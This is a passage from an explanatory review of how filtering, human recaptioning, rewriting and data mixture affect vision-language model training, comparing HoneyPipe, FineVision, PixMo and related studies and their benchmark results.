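To measure the effect of their pipeline, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three versions of the data.

| Version | Examples | Answers | Rank on the benchmarks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.2 million | Original | Third |
| Filtered | 960,000 | Original | Second |
| Filtered and rewritten | 960,000 | Step-by-step | First |

The model improved when trained on the second version of the dataset, which has 20% fewer examples than the first. Zhang and colleagues credit the removal of noise together with their selection of data. Selection matters here because the second version contains the original answers to the examples that survived the whole pipeline. For questions that had definite answers and went through the check, another model had given the same answer as the original. In effect, comparing the originals with the rewrites served to find wrong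 originals.

The gain from the second version to the third was larger, and clearest on tests of reasoning about mathematics and charts. Correcting wrong answers can't have been the main cause, since the check ensured that the new conclusions matched the old ones.

Human ratings support the reading that the explanations made these answers more useful for training but no more accurate. Fourteen people compared the original and rewritten answers to 38 questions. They rated the two equally accurate in 84% of the 532 comparisons, and in the rest they favored the rewrite 42 times and the original 45 times. On reasoning, they preferred the rewrite in 73% of comparisons.

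A low benchmark score can be mistaken for evidence of bad training data, as the results for Bee-8B, the model trained on the full dataset, show. After instruction tuning, it scored 84.0 on POPE, below LLaVA-OneVision-7B's 88.4, even though HoneyPipe had used LLaVA-OneVision's data as one of its sources. But an earlier checkpoint of Bee-8B scored 88.0 with short reasoning and 84.4 with long reasoning. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from long reasoning on simple questions, which has little to do with whether the training answers were correct.

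### Asking people to start again

Developers can avoid both the mistakes in existing annotations and a model's guesses by paying people to describe the images from scratch. For the captions in PixMo, people described each image aloud and software transcribed the speech. Honey-Data-15M includes about 707,000 of these captions.

Having people describe images aloud removes the main weakness of LLaVA-Instruct, whose text was written by a language model that couldn't see the images. Speech recognition still garbled some of the descriptions. Careful human descriptions can also contain details too fine for the model being trained, as DOCCI's did.

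The PixMo team trained Molmo-7B-D on its own data. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model scored 89.0 on the hallucination test POPE, the highest of the seven models listed. It scored 15 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision-7B on HallusionBench, another hallucination test, but almost 12 points lower on the mathematics test MathVista. This is roughly what one would hope for from good descriptions, but the two models differ in too many other ways to credit the captions.

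Recent pipelines tend to combine people and models. For Multi-PixMo (2026), Baiamonte and colleagues had a model write most of the new answers and annotators correct the counts, which reserves expensive human labour for a task where the model is known to be weak. Qi and Wang (2026) had model judges confirm labels before training. Their model improved on independently labelled questions only with this check.

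### When deleting examples doesn't help

These results make it surprising that FineVision, the largest open collection, worked best unfiltered. Wiedmann and colleagues had models rate all 88.9 million of its turns from 1 to 5 on four axes, then trained models only on turns that scored above a threshold, first for each axis and then for all four together. Filtering generally brought no improvement over training on the full dataset, which also gave better results than the combined filter.

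The instructions for the ratings explain a good deal.

| Axis | What the instructions supply | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question and answer | A direct and complete answer with accurate, relevant information |
| Formatting | Question and answer | Clean, well-structured text |
| Visual dependency | Question | A question that requires specific visual details |
| Image-question correspondence | Image and question | An image with everything the question needs |

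Only the relevance scale mentions accuracy, and the judge for that axis is a text-only model. It can detect that Paris isn't the capital of Italy, but it can't check whether a traffic light is red. A different judge receives the image, but without the answer. The question "What colour is the traffic light?" with the false answer "Green" could therefore earn a 5 on every axis, because the example is relevant, tidy, dependent on the image, and well matched to the photograph.

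Wiedmann and colleagues conclude from this experiment only that their particular scores make poor filters, and they point to other projects that did gain from selecting data. The experiment isn't evidence that wrong answers are harmless.

Two other studies found something similar. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a model scored 55.2 when trained on unfiltered data, compared with 54.2 and 51.3 when the data was passed through two different filters. *DataComp-VLM* (2026) found that the mixture of data sources mattered more than filtering.

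The 2026 study *20/20* reports a gain of 11.7 points from curation. Its authors sell data curation, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a large gain. The figure may well be right, but curation usually includes choosing sources, setting their proportions and rewriting text as well as removing errors, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the wrong answers had been doing.

### Why the results conflict

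The best explanation for the different results of FineVision and HoneyPipe is that their filters measured different things. Both teams deleted examples and kept the original answers to the rest. HoneyPipe filtered partly by whether a second model had reached the same answer, and the resulting model improved. FineVision filtered by four qualities that a false answer can easily have. The experiments by Qi and Wang fit the same pattern, as does the self-validation method of Gou and colleagues, in which a model checked the target answers against the images.

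Even an excellent filter may improve a model only slightly. When Gou and colleagues corrupted half of the answers, their Llama model's score fell by 12.6 points. If the loss grew in proportion to the errors, a dataset with 5% wrong answers would lower a model's score by about 1.3 points, and removing them all would recover no more than that. The real loss from random errors is probably smaller, since right answers would still far outnumber wrong ones. Systematic errors could lower scores more on the questions they affect, but an average over many benchmarks might barely change. It would be hard to gain 11.7 points by deleting wrong answers alone unless the original data was terrible.

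Filters also change the mix of tasks in a dataset. Mathematics scored lower than other categories on all four of FineVision's axes, and plain text transcription scored lower on relevance and formatting. Captions and general questions scored high on visual dependency but low on image-question correspondence. Scores on these two visual axes tend to move in opposite directions, so a filter that requires high scores on both will remove many examples because of their task type. A model trained on the remaining data sees fewer captions, formulas and pages of text, and the 11 benchmarks test several of the related skills.

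Wiedmann and colleagues also found that deleting a small share of training images can noticeably lower scores. When they removed images that closely resembled those in public benchmarks, FineVision lost only 1.02% of its images, but the model's average score fell by 1.6 points. Removing 2.29% of Cambrian-7M, an older collection, lowered the score by 3.7 points. Some of that loss is expected because the removed images included leaked test images. The matching program also flags charts that share a template but show different numbers, so some of the loss may come from removing legitimate training examples. A quality filter could accidentally remove the same sort of images and appear harmful even if it had correctly identified bad examples.

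Changing the mixture can improve a model without anyone checking an answer. Zhang and colleagues selected one million examples from Honey-Data-15M by setting a share for each topic and giving larger shares to sources they had rated highly. Within each source, they picked 60% of their selection from the examples with the longest answers and the rest at random. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on a million random examples. Both sets had already been cleaned the same way, so the difference comes from their composition. Size and mixture probably also explain much of FineVision's lead of 5.1 to 14.3 points over other collections.

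Randomly deleting as many examples from each category as the filter removed would separate the effect of lost variety from the effect of losing good answers. Wiedmann and colleagues don't report such a control. Their standard training run lasts 20,000 steps. If they kept that length for the filtered data, the model also saw each remaining example more often than in the unfiltered run.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. The FineVision experiments used a model with 460 million parameters, while MiniGPT-4 and Bee-8B have 7 and 8 billion. But small models also suffer from wrong answers. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model that Gou and colleagues trained lost 9.8 points when half of its training answers were false, compared with 14.2 for the 7-billion one. A filter that removed enough wrong answers should therefore have helped even a model as small as FineVision's. Size could still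 affect how much variety a model needs, but experiments at one size can't show whether it does.

Developers can rewrite wrong answers or delete the examples that contain them. HalluciDoctor rewrote answers in LLaVA-Instruct but kept all 158,000 examples, which preserved the mix of images and tasks. This helps with long descriptions, where deleting an example because of one false noun would also discard a hundred accurate words. A wrong one-word answer has no accurate part to keep, so the developer needs to find a trustworthy replacement or delete the example.

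Rewriting has produced some of the largest gains, but it changes more than whether the answers are correct. HoneyPipe's rewrites contain reasoning from much larger models, which can help a student model even if every original answer was correct. Measuring the effect of repair alone would require replacing only the wrong answers, keeping the length and style of the originals, and leaving everything else unchanged. Gou and colleagues came close by training on falsified answers and then on clean ones, but they had introduced the errors themselves.
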